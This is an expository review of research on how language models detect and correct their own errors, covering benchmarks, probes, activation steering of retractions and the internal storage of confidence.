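They compared this shift with a direction for toxicity, computed separately from toxic and harmless texts. The shift pointed towards the harmless end, even when the direction came from an unrelated collection of texts. A request to make the completion "more concise" produced a shift that aligned much more weakly with the direction. Some alignment is unsurprising, because the model's states will reflect that the revised response is less toxic.

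To test whether the average shift has a causal effect, Lee and colleagues added it to the hidden states while a model processed an ordinary first request, with no instruction to revise. This lowered toxicity more than the revision prompt did in all six models. They report the best result over many layers and strengths, which favours the intervention in this comparison. The result shows that the shift is sufficient to lower toxicity but not that it is necessary, since they did not remove it from a model that was responding to the prompt.

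Qwen2.5-7B also made harmless completions offensive when prompted to, raising their average toxicity from 0.017 to 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had not found an error in the harmless text, and nothing suggests that it has to find one to make toxic text harmless. But the request to revise explains changes of tone better than changes of fact, because "make it non-toxic" specifies the property the new text should have, while "check your answer" does not specify which city should replace Sydney.

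### The same error in two roles

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* compares how a model continues from the same wrong answer in the user's message and in its own turn. The errors range from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in GSM8K solutions and mistakes that language models made on harder mathematics. The score is the share of cases in which the model ends with the right answer. Tsui calls the shortfall for "own" errors the blind spot:

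blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On the trivial questions, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in 79.7 per cent of cases when the error was in the user's turn and in 13.6 per cent when it was in the model's own turn. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of the second rate to the first, which here is 1 − 0.136/0.797 = 0.829. It would be 0 if the role made no difference and 1 if the model never recovered from an error in its own turn. The average over 14 models and the three sets of problems was 0.645.

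Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3 per cent. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Problems | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 0.910 | 0.499 | 0.957 |
| GSM8K with an inserted error | 0.881 | 0.183 | 0.796 |
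| Harder mathematics | 0.620 | 0.200 | 0.504 |

The models could evidently solve most of these problems, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the low scores in the middle column. Tsui attributes the scores to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, learn from text full of such words and have little or no blind spot. Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of such text, and its accuracy on GSM8K errors in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the training seems to have taught the model to reconsider its answers rather than to do mathematics better.

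The two roles also differ in what the model has to do next. It can stop after "The answer is 3." in its own turn, but if the sentence ends the user's message, it has to reply, and a reply to a wrong sum is a natural place for a correction. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the statement from the effect of where it stands in the conversation.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* removes part of this difficulty. Its experiments place a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and ask the model to audit that reasoning in every condition. Some conditions also present a copy of the step as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. These copies raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the step by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. For Qwen2.5 72B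 on mathematics, labelling the copy as memory raised the rate from 16.7 to 70.0 per cent. Repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so the label mattered more than the repetition. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors had little effect, and two of the three wordings lowered the rate.

The role had little effect on the final answers in that study, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the error, but it had a large effect in Tsui's benchmark. The request for an audit may explain the difference, since it made every model continue working, whereas a model in Tsui's own-turn condition could end its answer at the mistake. A correction can therefore depend on the model having a reason to continue as well as on its judging that something is wrong. *The Self-Correction Illusion* also reports that a probe on the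 final layer did not predict which trials would end in a correction, but the probe covered only one layer and few trials, so there could be a signal elsewhere.

To find out how the role acts inside the model, Tsui took the hidden state at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the roles:

d = average of (h in the model's turn − h in the user's turn)

Subtracting d from the state at that token makes an error in the model's turn look more like one in the user's. On the GSM8K problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9 per cent to 25.8 at a strength of 3 and 31.4 at a strength of 5. Random directions of the same size left accuracy below 3 per cent, and adding d lowered it to almost zero. Accuracy was 65.2 per cent when the error was in the user's turn, so steering recovered less than half of the difference. Subtracting d also raised accuracy on the other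 two sets of problems, and it did the same in Qwen2.5 7B except on the trivial questions, where Qwen had little room to improve. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant's turn before correcting the error, as it would after a user's message.

This is causal evidence about self-correction, but the direction d is a role signal rather than an error signal. The same wrong answer appears on both sides of the subtraction, so information about its wrongness largely cancels out. The model can correct a mistake under one label but not correct the same words under another, so the content of a mistake alone does not determine whether the model will correct it. "Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism, since it hardly moves the hidden state along d.

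Changing the role or adding "Wait" may give the model a chance to retract its answer, while the judgement that the answer is wrong comes from elsewhere. The benchmark does not show whether that judgement is already present when the error occurs or arises only as the model continues. It also contains only wrong answers, so it cannot show how often the same interventions would make a model abandon a right one.

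Whether an error appears in the user's turn or the model's matters much less when the model made the error itself. Tsui collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had left uncorrected in their own answers. Because he selected only uncorrected errors, accuracy in the model's turn is zero and the blind-spot formula can't be applied. He instead presented each error as the user's to the model that had made it. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Tsui regards this as a minimum for the errors the models had the knowledge to catch, but it may include some lucky second attempts, since he counted right answers and not recognised mistakes.

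### Checking arithmetic by matching digits

If a model does check an answer by reading it, the check may be shallow. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters check a sum they are given. In a typical problem, the text adds 5 and 8 to get 13, then states that Jane has 13 apples. The model then completes a statement about whether the solution is valid. When the researchers changed only one of the two 13s to a wrong number, three of the models distinguished faulty solutions from correct ones in 86 to 99 per cent of pairs, and Qwen2.5 1.5B did so in about 60 per cent.

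The researchers then put the same wrong number in both places, so that 5 + 8 = 16 and Jane has 16 apples. Qwen's score fell to 12 per cent, mostly because it accepted the faulty solutions. Yet all four models gave the correct sum whenever they had to complete the addition themselves.

The cause lay in certain attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. These heads, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, attend strongly from a digit in the conclusion to the corresponding digit in the sum when the two match. The researchers ran Qwen on a text with 16 in both the sum and the conclusion, and patched in the activity of six consistency heads from a text where only the sum was wrong. This was enough to control the model's verdict. The signal behind the verdict was therefore a mismatch between two numbers in the text, not a comparison with the correct sum.

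Probes could decode the correct sum only from the higher layers, but the digit matching happens in the lower and middle ones. Attention at a given layer can read only the states that other tokens have when they enter that layer, so a middle layer cannot use a result that a higher layer computed at an earlier token. To make the sum available to the lower layers, the team took the state after layer 22 at the first digit of the sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This raised accuracy on the doubled errors by about 81 percentage points.

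The same restriction applies to a stored evaluation. A judgement that first appears in a high layer at "Sydney" can influence later tokens only through the few layers above it, so little further computation is possible. Writing removes this restriction because written tokens enter at the bottom of the network. If the model writes out the sum again and gets 13, every layer can compare that number with 16. This may partly explain why models correct themselves more when something makes them continue.

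The digit matching is hard to classify as a fresh evaluation. Most of the connections that matter for the verdict are at the number in the conclusion, and fewer are at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its verdict. The model therefore compares the digits while it processes the number and uses the result when it gives its verdict. Unless the model has already read that a check is coming, this is a stored evaluation of whether two numbers agree, not of whether 16 is right. The experiment covers only small models and single-digit additions, and the models had to judge a solution, not correct one.

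### Corrections to altered reasoning

Models also correct mistakes when nobody asks them to check. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered the text, for example by moving a decimal point or changing a multiplication to a division. Each of the seven models continued from its altered text as though it had written all of it. No prompt asked the models to revise, so a request to revise cannot explain the corrections they made.

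On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved 96.4 per cent of the problems without an alteration and 89.3 per cent with one. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special training in long reasoning, fell from 96.4 to 43.1 per cent, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0 to 10.8 per cent. Llama could still recover in a large minority of cases, but most of the models failed more often than they recovered.

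In some corrections, the model states how the solution conflicts with the problem. One problem states that a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5 and arrived at 15 dollars an hour. Llama 3.3 70B continued, "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate". A model can produce this correction by comparing the solution with the question, without any earlier judgement. But it could also have registered the conflict at "1.5" and used that information two sentences later. The wording gives the reason for the correction but doesn't show when the model first detected the error.

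Silver and colleagues also had all seven models continue the same set of altered solutions, begun by a different model. Most recovered about as often as they had from their own altered solutions. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, solved 46.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems this way. The exception was QwQ, an early reasoning model, which dropped from 66.4 to 24.0 per cent. Its re-examination of its work seemed to depend on text in its own style. The similar results for the other models suggest that they respond to what the text contains, not to which model began it. Like other results from prefilled text, these results are not evidence against storage.

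Silver and colleagues point out that the alterations may have made correction unusually easy, because another model chose them and they often contradict something nearby. A model's own mistakes are more likely to agree with the rest of what it has written, which may help to explain why so few of the natural errors in Tsui's test led to a right answer. A factual error may not conflict with anything in the text. For example, the question about Australia's capital contains no other city to compare with "Sydney", so a check, whether at the answer or later, must draw on what the model learned in training.

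## Retracting factual answers: changing the model's belief in its answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that changing the hidden state at the last token of a factual answer could make a model retract the answer or stop it from doing so. No user questioned the answers, so a user's challenge cannot explain the retractions.

### Errors that the model can recognise

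A model would not be expected to retract an answer that is supported by everything it has learned. Yang and Jia therefore built a separate test set for each model from errors that the model could recognise. In the Wikidata questions, the model has to name a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. In the Celebrity questions, it has to name a child of a given parent, which models get wrong more often than naming a celebrity's parent. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the politician question, Yang and Jia asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. If it replied "Chicago", it had contradicted its own answer, and they added the example to the test set. They also added correct answers for which the model got all the separate questions right.

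The researchers then prefilled each question and answer and let the model continue. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether the continuation retracted the answer, and agreed with human raters on 77 of 80 examples. The criterion was fairly loose, since a continuation counted as a retraction even if it only stated a fact that conflicted with the question, such as a birthplace in a different city.

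Retractions were rare. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 25.8 per cent of its wrong answers on Wikidata and 14.8 per cent on Celebrity. The rates were 11.2 and 2.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, and 13.2 and 1.5 per cent for Olmo 2 7B, but the larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53.0 per cent on its own Wikidata set. When Llama 8B did retract a Wikidata answer, the answer was wrong about 90 per cent of the time, although half the answers in the set were right. The retraction rate also depended on the wording of the question. Llama 8B retracted 46.1 per cent of the wrong answers when the question began "Can you name", but 5.8 per cent when it ended "Just name one."

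### A probe for belief

To find out what distinguishes the retracted answers, Yang and Jia trained a linear probe at each layer on the hidden states after 2,400 answers to other factual questions. Half of these answers were right, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong ones. The labels recorded whether each answer was true, not whether a model had retracted it. Yang and Jia treat the probe's score as a measure of the model's belief, its internal assessment of whether the answer is true, which may be wrong.

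On the test sets, the probe gave high scores to answers the model kept and low scores to answers it retracted, whether or not they were correct. So the probe, though trained to detect truth, predicted retraction better than it predicted truth. Measures of uncertainty hardly predicted retraction. For Llama 8B on Wikidata, the AUROC was 0.518 for the entropy of the answer's tokens and 0.533 for the share of five sampled answers that agreed with the given one. By these measures, near-ties between answers do not explain the model's retractions, though they can explain why a model changes its answer on a second attempt.

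The odd result makes more sense if a probe trained on truth labels also captures the model's own judgement, which usually agrees with the labels. To separate truth from judgement, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether they believed their own answers, then compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu used the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers in mathematics as a direction for ranking answers about films, then did the reverse. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank the endorsed errors above the rejected right answers, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87. The states came from the end of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were among the four models, so Yang and Jia's probe may well have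 picked up the same judgement.

### Steering at the last token of the answer

To test whether belief causes retraction, Yang and Jia computed a belief direction from the same training answers:

vₗ = average state for right answers − average state for wrong answers

hₗ′ = hₗ + αvₗ

Here l is the layer, and both averages use the state at the answer's last token. A positive α pushes the state towards belief, and a negative α pushes it towards disbelief. For Llama 8B, the researchers used a steering strength of 1.2 at layers 6 to 14. They steered only at the answer's last token, so the answer's text stayed the same and the model generated the continuation without further steering.

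Pushing the models towards disbelief in their answers made all three smaller models retract more than 70 per cent of the answers in each test set. Pushing towards belief reduced retraction to almost nothing. These opposite effects are hard to explain as a general disturbance of the model.

The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama 8B retracted on the Wikidata test set, which has 601 wrong answers and 601 right ones. The figures for right answers were calculated from the recall and precision that Yang and Jia report. For the last two columns, they added "is" after the answer so that the model could not stop there.

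| Change at the last answer token | Wrong answers | Right answers | Wrong, with "is" | Right, with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 2.8 | 57.4 | 12.1 |
| Steering towards disbelief | 92.7 | 87.0 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| Steering towards belief | 0.7 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.5 |
| Only the attention weights from the disbelief run | 27.3 | 5.5 | 59.4 | 17.8 |
| Only the value vectors from the disbelief run | 54.4 | 49.3 | 97.8 | 95.2 |

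Steering a model towards disbelieving its answer is enough to make it retract that answer, even when the answer is right. When steered this way, Llama retracted right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

### Two pathways from belief to retraction

Steering affects retraction partly by changing whether the model keeps writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama 8B stopped immediately after 74.1 per cent of the Wikidata answers. Steering towards disbelief reduced this to 0.2 per cent, and steering towards belief raised it to 98.7 per cent. When the model continued, it tended to add facts such as the person's birthplace or profession, which it could then compare with the question.

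Adding "is" isolates this pathway. Without steering, it more than doubled the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted, while Llama still retracted far fewer right answers. Llama could therefore often tell wrong answers from right ones when it had to continue. On Celebrity, however, Llama retracted about the same share of wrong answers with "is" (14.3 per cent) as without it (14.8 per cent). Stopping also cannot explain why the other models retract so rarely, because without steering Qwen stopped after only 0.3 per cent of the Wikidata answers and Olmo after 5.6 per cent.

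The second pathway is attention. Once "is" follows the answer, later tokens can receive the steered information only by attending to the answer. Steering towards disbelief slightly increased the attention weights on the answer, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Yang and Jia patched the weights from the 48 attention heads that changed most into an unsteered run, but this had little effect. They then patched the value vectors at the answer's last token, which carry the information that other tokens receive from it. With "is" added, this reproduced the full effect of steering in Llama on Wikidata, and about 60 per cent of it on Celebrity. In Qwen, patching the value vectors raised the retraction of wrong Wikidata answers from 9.5 to 90.5 per cent, while patching the attention weights gave 8.8 per cent. Within this pathway, the change in the information later tokens received mattered much more than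 the increase in attention to the answer.

This is the path a stored evaluation would take from the end of the answer. But the experimenters put the signal there, so the result shows that the path works but doesn't show how often the model uses it without intervention.

### A signal that starts a check

The two pathways suggest how stored and fresh evaluation could be stages of one process. Low belief at the end of the answer makes the model keep writing and state a birthplace, which it then compares with the question.

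The row for steering towards belief is evidence for a separate second stage. With "is" added, Llama still retracted 32.1 per cent of the wrong answers and hardly any right ones, even though the state at the answer had been steered towards belief. The simplest explanation is that the model evaluated the answer again from the name and the question. But the steering may also have left some of the original signal in place.

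Steering towards disbelief fits the two-stage account less well. For every right answer in the test set, Llama had answered the separate questions correctly, so an accurate check would have confirmed the answer. When steered, Llama still retracted 87 per cent of these answers. In one steered response that Yang and Jia print, the statement that Giannina Braschi is not the answer comes before the fact that supports it, her birthplace of San Juan. Steering therefore seems to have influenced the result of the check as well as starting it.

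Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, observed such an influence directly. They steered Qwen2.5 14B towards the wrong verdict on simple questions and had it write its reasoning before it answered. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". So a written check doesn't safeguard against errors if the signal that triggers it also biases what the model writes.

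A less forceful trigger can leave the model freer to judge whether its answer was wrong. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), a user replied to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When limited to 96 tokens for its response, Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 per cent and abandoned 13.6 per cent. The model revised its answers after a challenge, not spontaneously, but the results show that a trigger with no information about the answer can lead to selective correction when the model can write a longer response.

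Correcting arithmetic takes more than rejecting a wrong step, because the model must also work out the right result. Yang and Jia collected 188 wrong solutions by Llama 8B to GSM8K problems and had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token in each. They steered that token and the nine before it, using the belief direction from the factual questions. In one problem, a computer restarts 40 per cent of the way through a download, and the download has to begin again. Llama had written that 60 per cent remained. After being steered towards disbelief, it went on to write that the download had to restart from the beginning, and used the full file size.

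Steering towards disbelief led to the right answer in 37.8 per cent of the 188 cases, compared with 17.6 per cent for steering towards belief. All the solutions had been wrong without steering, so disturbing the calculation in either direction probably produced some of these successes. The difference between the two rates, which matches the improvement of around 20 per cent that Yang and Jia report, is therefore a better estimate of what disbelief contributed than the full 37.8 per cent. The experimenters also supplied the location of the error, which models often fail to find for themselves.

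A model can selectively retract wrong answers without first writing out relevant facts. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama 8B to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". On Wikidata, the fine-tuned model rejected 84.5 per cent of the wrong answers and about 24 per cent of the right ones. It wrote no facts about the person before its verdict, so it must have relied on the question, the answer and the few tokens after it. Fine-tuning also lowered the probe's scores for wrong answers, and steering along the original belief direction still changed the verdicts. However, fine-tuning may have created some of this ability, and the model did less well on questions unlike those in training.

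### Belief, or a disposition to say "no"

Steering along the belief direction might simply make negative words more likely. When Yang and Jia steered Llama at layers 0 to 30, it kept writing "nor" after the answer, and doubling the steering strength in Olmo often produced "Nope". The wording was more natural at the chosen settings, but part of the effect could still have come from a smaller increase in the probability of the same words.

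Other evidence indicates that the direction tracked something more general than the word "no". The training answers contained no verdicts for it to copy. When Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y, swapping their meanings to cancel out any preference for a letter, the transferred direction still followed the models' judgements. Lu notes that the direction could be tracking endorsement of the answer, commitment to it, or a judgement of its correctness.

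A broader tendency to agree or disagree is harder to rule out. Lu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B's opinions on value statements, such as whether abortion should be legal, to find a direction in the model. This direction correlated at 0.995 with one that separated true from false statements about alphabetical order. Steering along it changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". If the belief direction overlaps with this one, the model may represent disbelief in the answer "Hillary Clinton" and disapproval of a policy in much the same way.

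The layer also affects what a probe detects. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." At layers 4 to 10, these probes gave almost exactly reversed results on sentences containing "not". They may have detected that Paris and France are associated, regardless of what the sentence claimed. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. Yang and Jia steered the same model at layers 6 to 14, so their direction probably mixes association with truth. The mixture could still act as an error signal when the model answers a question with a bare name, because being associated and being correct are then nearly the same thing.

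Another possibility is that the signal reflects the model's commitment to its answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a correctness probe to the first answers of Qwen2.5 7B and then had a user ask each question again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer, so it seemed to track persistence rather than correctness. Four of the other five models did not show this reliably on new questions, and Tran did not intervene on the models' internal states.

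### Whether the steering resembles anything natural

A strength of 1 shifts a state by the average difference between right and wrong answers at that layer. Yang and Jia used a strength of 1.2 for Llama at nine successive layers. Each shift carries over into later layers, so the total by layer 14 could be several times that average difference. They used a strength of 2.5 at nine layers for Qwen and 1.5 at 23 layers for Olmo. They chose these strengths and layers because the settings produced retractions on ten wrong answers set aside for the purpose.

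Without steering, Llama retracted wrong Wikidata answers about nine times as often as right ones, but steering it towards disbelief removed almost all of this difference. Hu found a similar limit in *One Axis, No Brake*, where models saw that their peers disagreed with them. Steering along a correctness direction changed how often Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers, but harmful and helpful revisions rose and fell together, within five percentage points. Steering applies the same push whatever the answer is, whereas a natural error signal would have to vary with the answer.

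Yang and Jia produced retractions by steering the model with a large artificial change. Using a probe, they also found that natural variation along much the same direction as the steering correlates with retraction, but it remains open whether this variation is large enough to cause retractions by itself.

### Why the probe misses recognisable errors

Every wrong answer in the test sets contradicted an answer the model gave when asked separately, yet the probe gave most of them high scores. One likely reason is that the model produced them through the same process as its correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama does have a real association with Chicago, but he was not born there.

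Cheang and colleagues classed an error as driven by an association if blocking attention to the subject's name changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer. In Llama 3 8B, detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Hillary Clinton was a senator for New York, so her name fits both the profession and the city in the question. The hidden state at her name may therefore resemble the state at a correct answer.

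The separate question also gives the model a different task, since it only has to recall a city to say where Hillary Clinton was born. To reject her name as an answer, it has to recall that city and compare it with New York within the remaining layers. It may never do so at that token, in which case there is no judgement for the probe to detect. Once the model has written "Chicago", every layer can use the city at the following tokens, just as it can use a sum written out in arithmetic.

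Llama's activations at the answer still contain some of the missing information. Yang and Jia trained another probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, rather than GPT-4-turbo's, and it classified 81.9 per cent of similar answers correctly. They then used the probe's classification to choose which way to steer each answer. With this steering, Llama retracted 74.2 per cent of its wrong Wikidata answers, and 80.5 per cent of its retractions were justified. The probe may have relied partly on features peculiar to these questions, but it detected many errors that Llama did not retract without steering.

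## Confidence stored just after the answer and its role in detecting errors

Yang and Jia made a model retract its answers by steering its state at the end of the answer, so they supplied the signal that caused the retractions. In three papers from 2026, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a signal that a model produces at that point without steering. They traced the source of a model's stated confidence, tested whether confidence affects its decisions, and then asked whether the same stored signal helps it detect its own errors.

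### First-order and second-order confidence

The framework for these papers comes from research on human decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person judging whether something is moving left or right. The true direction d is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person receives a noisy internal impression X, which equals d on average, and answers "right" if X is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, given what the person knows.

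In a first-order model, the confidence comes from the same impression as the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two directions are equally likely beforehand, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X| / σ²))

This confidence can never fall below 0.5. Suppose the true direction is left, but the impression is 0.05, with σ = 1. The person wrongly answers "right", with a confidence of 0.52. They may be very unsure, but they cannot conclude that they are probably wrong, because an impression that favoured "left" would have made them answer "left".

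To detect the error, the person needs information that did not go into the answer. Fleming and Daw describe two ways of getting it. In a postdecisional model, further evidence arrives after the answer and adds to the first impression. If a second impression of −1 follows the 0.05, confidence in "right" drops to about 0.13. In a second-order model, confidence comes from a separate impression, which the person uses to judge their own answer much as they would judge someone else's. The more closely the two impressions are correlated, the fewer errors the person can detect, and if the impressions are identical, the model is first-order again. The answer also counts as evidence in a second-order model. In one simulation, confidence was about 0.7 even when the second impression favoured neither direction, because the person knew that their answers were usually right.

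For a language model, Kumaran and colleagues treat the log-probability of the answer as the first-order signal. The comparison is looser than with left and right because a question can have many possible answers. A model might choose "Sydney" with a probability of 0.4 when "Canberra" has 0.35 and other cities share the rest. These probabilities already imply that "Sydney" is more likely wrong than right, even though they rank it above "Canberra".

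If a model detects errors that its log-probabilities do not reveal, the simple first-order account is wrong. This does not establish the second-order account, because the postdecisional model also allows people to detect errors. A language model might detect its errors just by processing the same knowledge for longer after it has produced the answer.

### Where the model gathers its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model. They showed the model a question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a newline and an instruction to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, where the model produced its rating.

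The newline comes before the instruction, so confidence already present there is a stored evaluation, while confidence the model computes at the final colon is a new one.

The researchers computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average state for 25 answers with the lowest rating from the average for 25 with the highest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering at the newline worked best at layers 21 to 25, and steering at the colon worked best later, at layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the model stores its confidence at the newline and reads it at the colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at the last token before the answer.

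The two main steering strengths changed the state by 6 and 15 per cent of its typical size. At the lower strength, the steered state stayed as close to the original as ordinary newline states are to one another. At the higher strength, its cosine similarity to the original was about 0.99, slightly below the usual range of 0.998 to 1, although the paper describes all its interventions as staying within the natural range. The lower strength also changed the ratings, so moving the state outside its usual range does not explain the whole effect.

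For the patching test, the researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced each answer's tokens with averages at the input to the network. This removed what was specific to the answer, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original newline state at layer 25 alone recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, whereas restoring the next token recovered none. The newline state therefore contained enough information to restore only part of the confidence.

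The researchers swapped newline states between different questions to separate a judgement of the answer from the answer's content. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Both changes were larger than when the two answers had similar ratings. Because the two questions and their answers were unrelated, content cannot easily explain why the rating moved towards the confidence of the answer the state came from. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the newline holds an evaluation.

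The researchers also blocked attention between particular tokens to trace the information's path. They did this with the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon, and with a much shorter one that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. The table gives the approximate share of ratings that changed.

| Prompt | Attention that the researchers blocked | Ratings changed |
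|---|---|---|
| Short | From the colon to the question and answer | 10% |
| Short | From the colon to the newline | 21% |
| Short | From the newline to the answer | 20% |
| Long | From all later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| Long | From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, but the newline could still attend to the last answer token | 20% |

The 10 per cent in the first row is no more than the researchers got by blocking attention to an irrelevant token. They conclude that the colon does not compute confidence afresh from the question and answer. But the instruction's tokens can still attend to the answer when only the colon's attention is blocked. The model could therefore evaluate the answer afresh at those tokens and pass the result to the colon.

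The results for the long prompt indicate that the newline is one of several routes by which information about the answer reaches the rating. When only the newline could attend to the last answer token, the share of ratings that changed fell from 50 to 20 per cent. But when no later token could attend to the newline, 80 per cent of the ratings stayed the same, so the other tokens could largely make up for its absence, probably by attending to the answer directly.

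The stored confidence contains information beyond the answer's log-probability. Six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence. The newline state explained a further 38 per cent.

The main findings held for Qwen 2.5 7B and, in Gemma, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping the newline state also affected the rating, but replacing the state with an average did not. Information about confidence, as measured by probes, built up over the model's written reasoning and was strongest at the last token of that reasoning. The model could therefore draw on its reasoning to produce the rating even when the newline held nothing useful.

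### From confidence to behaviour

A model could store its confidence and use it only when someone asks for a rating. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether confidence also affects whether a model answers. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2 per cent of the questions.

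The researchers computed a direction from questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions on which it had little preference. They then steered the model along this direction on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of them when pushed hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent when pushed hardest towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent as the push changed from low to high confidence.

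This is a large effect, but the direction may represent something narrower than confidence. It came from the gap between the model's preference for an answer and its preference for abstaining, so steering along it may only have made abstaining more or less attractive. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1 per cent of the effect to a shift in confidence. However, they measured this shift by the probabilities of the four answers and of the option to abstain, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. The measure is therefore nearly the same as the decision it is supposed to explain.

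A correlational result from the same study avoids this problem. Before giving the models the option to abstain, the researchers measured confidence both from the output probabilities and by asking for a rating. In all four models tested, each measure helped predict later abstention even after accounting for the other. This was true of the stated rating even though it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The models' decisions were therefore related to something more than the strength of their preferred answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as consistent with second-order confidence but not proof of it.

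The study is only indirect evidence about self-correction because the researchers steered the model at the last token before the answer. A signal there can affect whether the model commits to an answer, but it cannot be a judgement of an answer the model has already written.

### Detecting and revising wrong answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues returned to the newline. Their procedure has three phases, each with its own prompt:

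1. The model answers a trivia question in a few words, without giving its reasoning, and states its confidence.
2. The model sees the question and its answer, followed by a newline and a request to verify the answer. It replies only with Y for correct or N for incorrect.
3. The model sees the question, its answer and the verdict it gave, and says what it now believes the correct answer is.

Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5 per cent of 7,227 questions correctly in the first phase and 79.2 per cent in the third. It judged 98 per cent of its right answers to be correct, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. It changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had judged incorrect, compared with 27 per cent of those it had judged correct. In both groups, around a third of the changed answers became right. The model's verdict on a wrong answer therefore predicted whether it would change the answer, but not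 whether the new answer would be right.

Detection does not account for all the revisions, because the model had just endorsed 328 (38 per cent) of the 856 wrong answers it changed. The request for the correct answer may have been enough to change them. But a probe on the newline state predicted, with an AUROC of 0.867, which endorsed errors the model would change, so these revisions were not random. The model's confidence in these answers may have been somewhat low, though not low enough for it to reject them.

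The improvement in accuracy may also be partly due to the length of the second answers. According to the paper's appendix, they were usually longer than the first answers and often included reasoning, which the first prompt forbade. Kumaran and colleagues point out that greedy decoding rules out random resampling, but the different prompt or the room to reason could still have had an effect. The study has no comparison in which the model answers again at the same length without seeing its first answer.

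In the clearest probing result, a probe on the newline state at layer 30 predicted whether the model would reply Y or N when asked to verify its answer, with an AUROC of 0.986 overall and 0.958 among wrong answers alone. The best combination of stated confidence and log-probability reached only 0.715 on the wrong answers. The model's verdict was therefore largely predictable before it read the request to verify.

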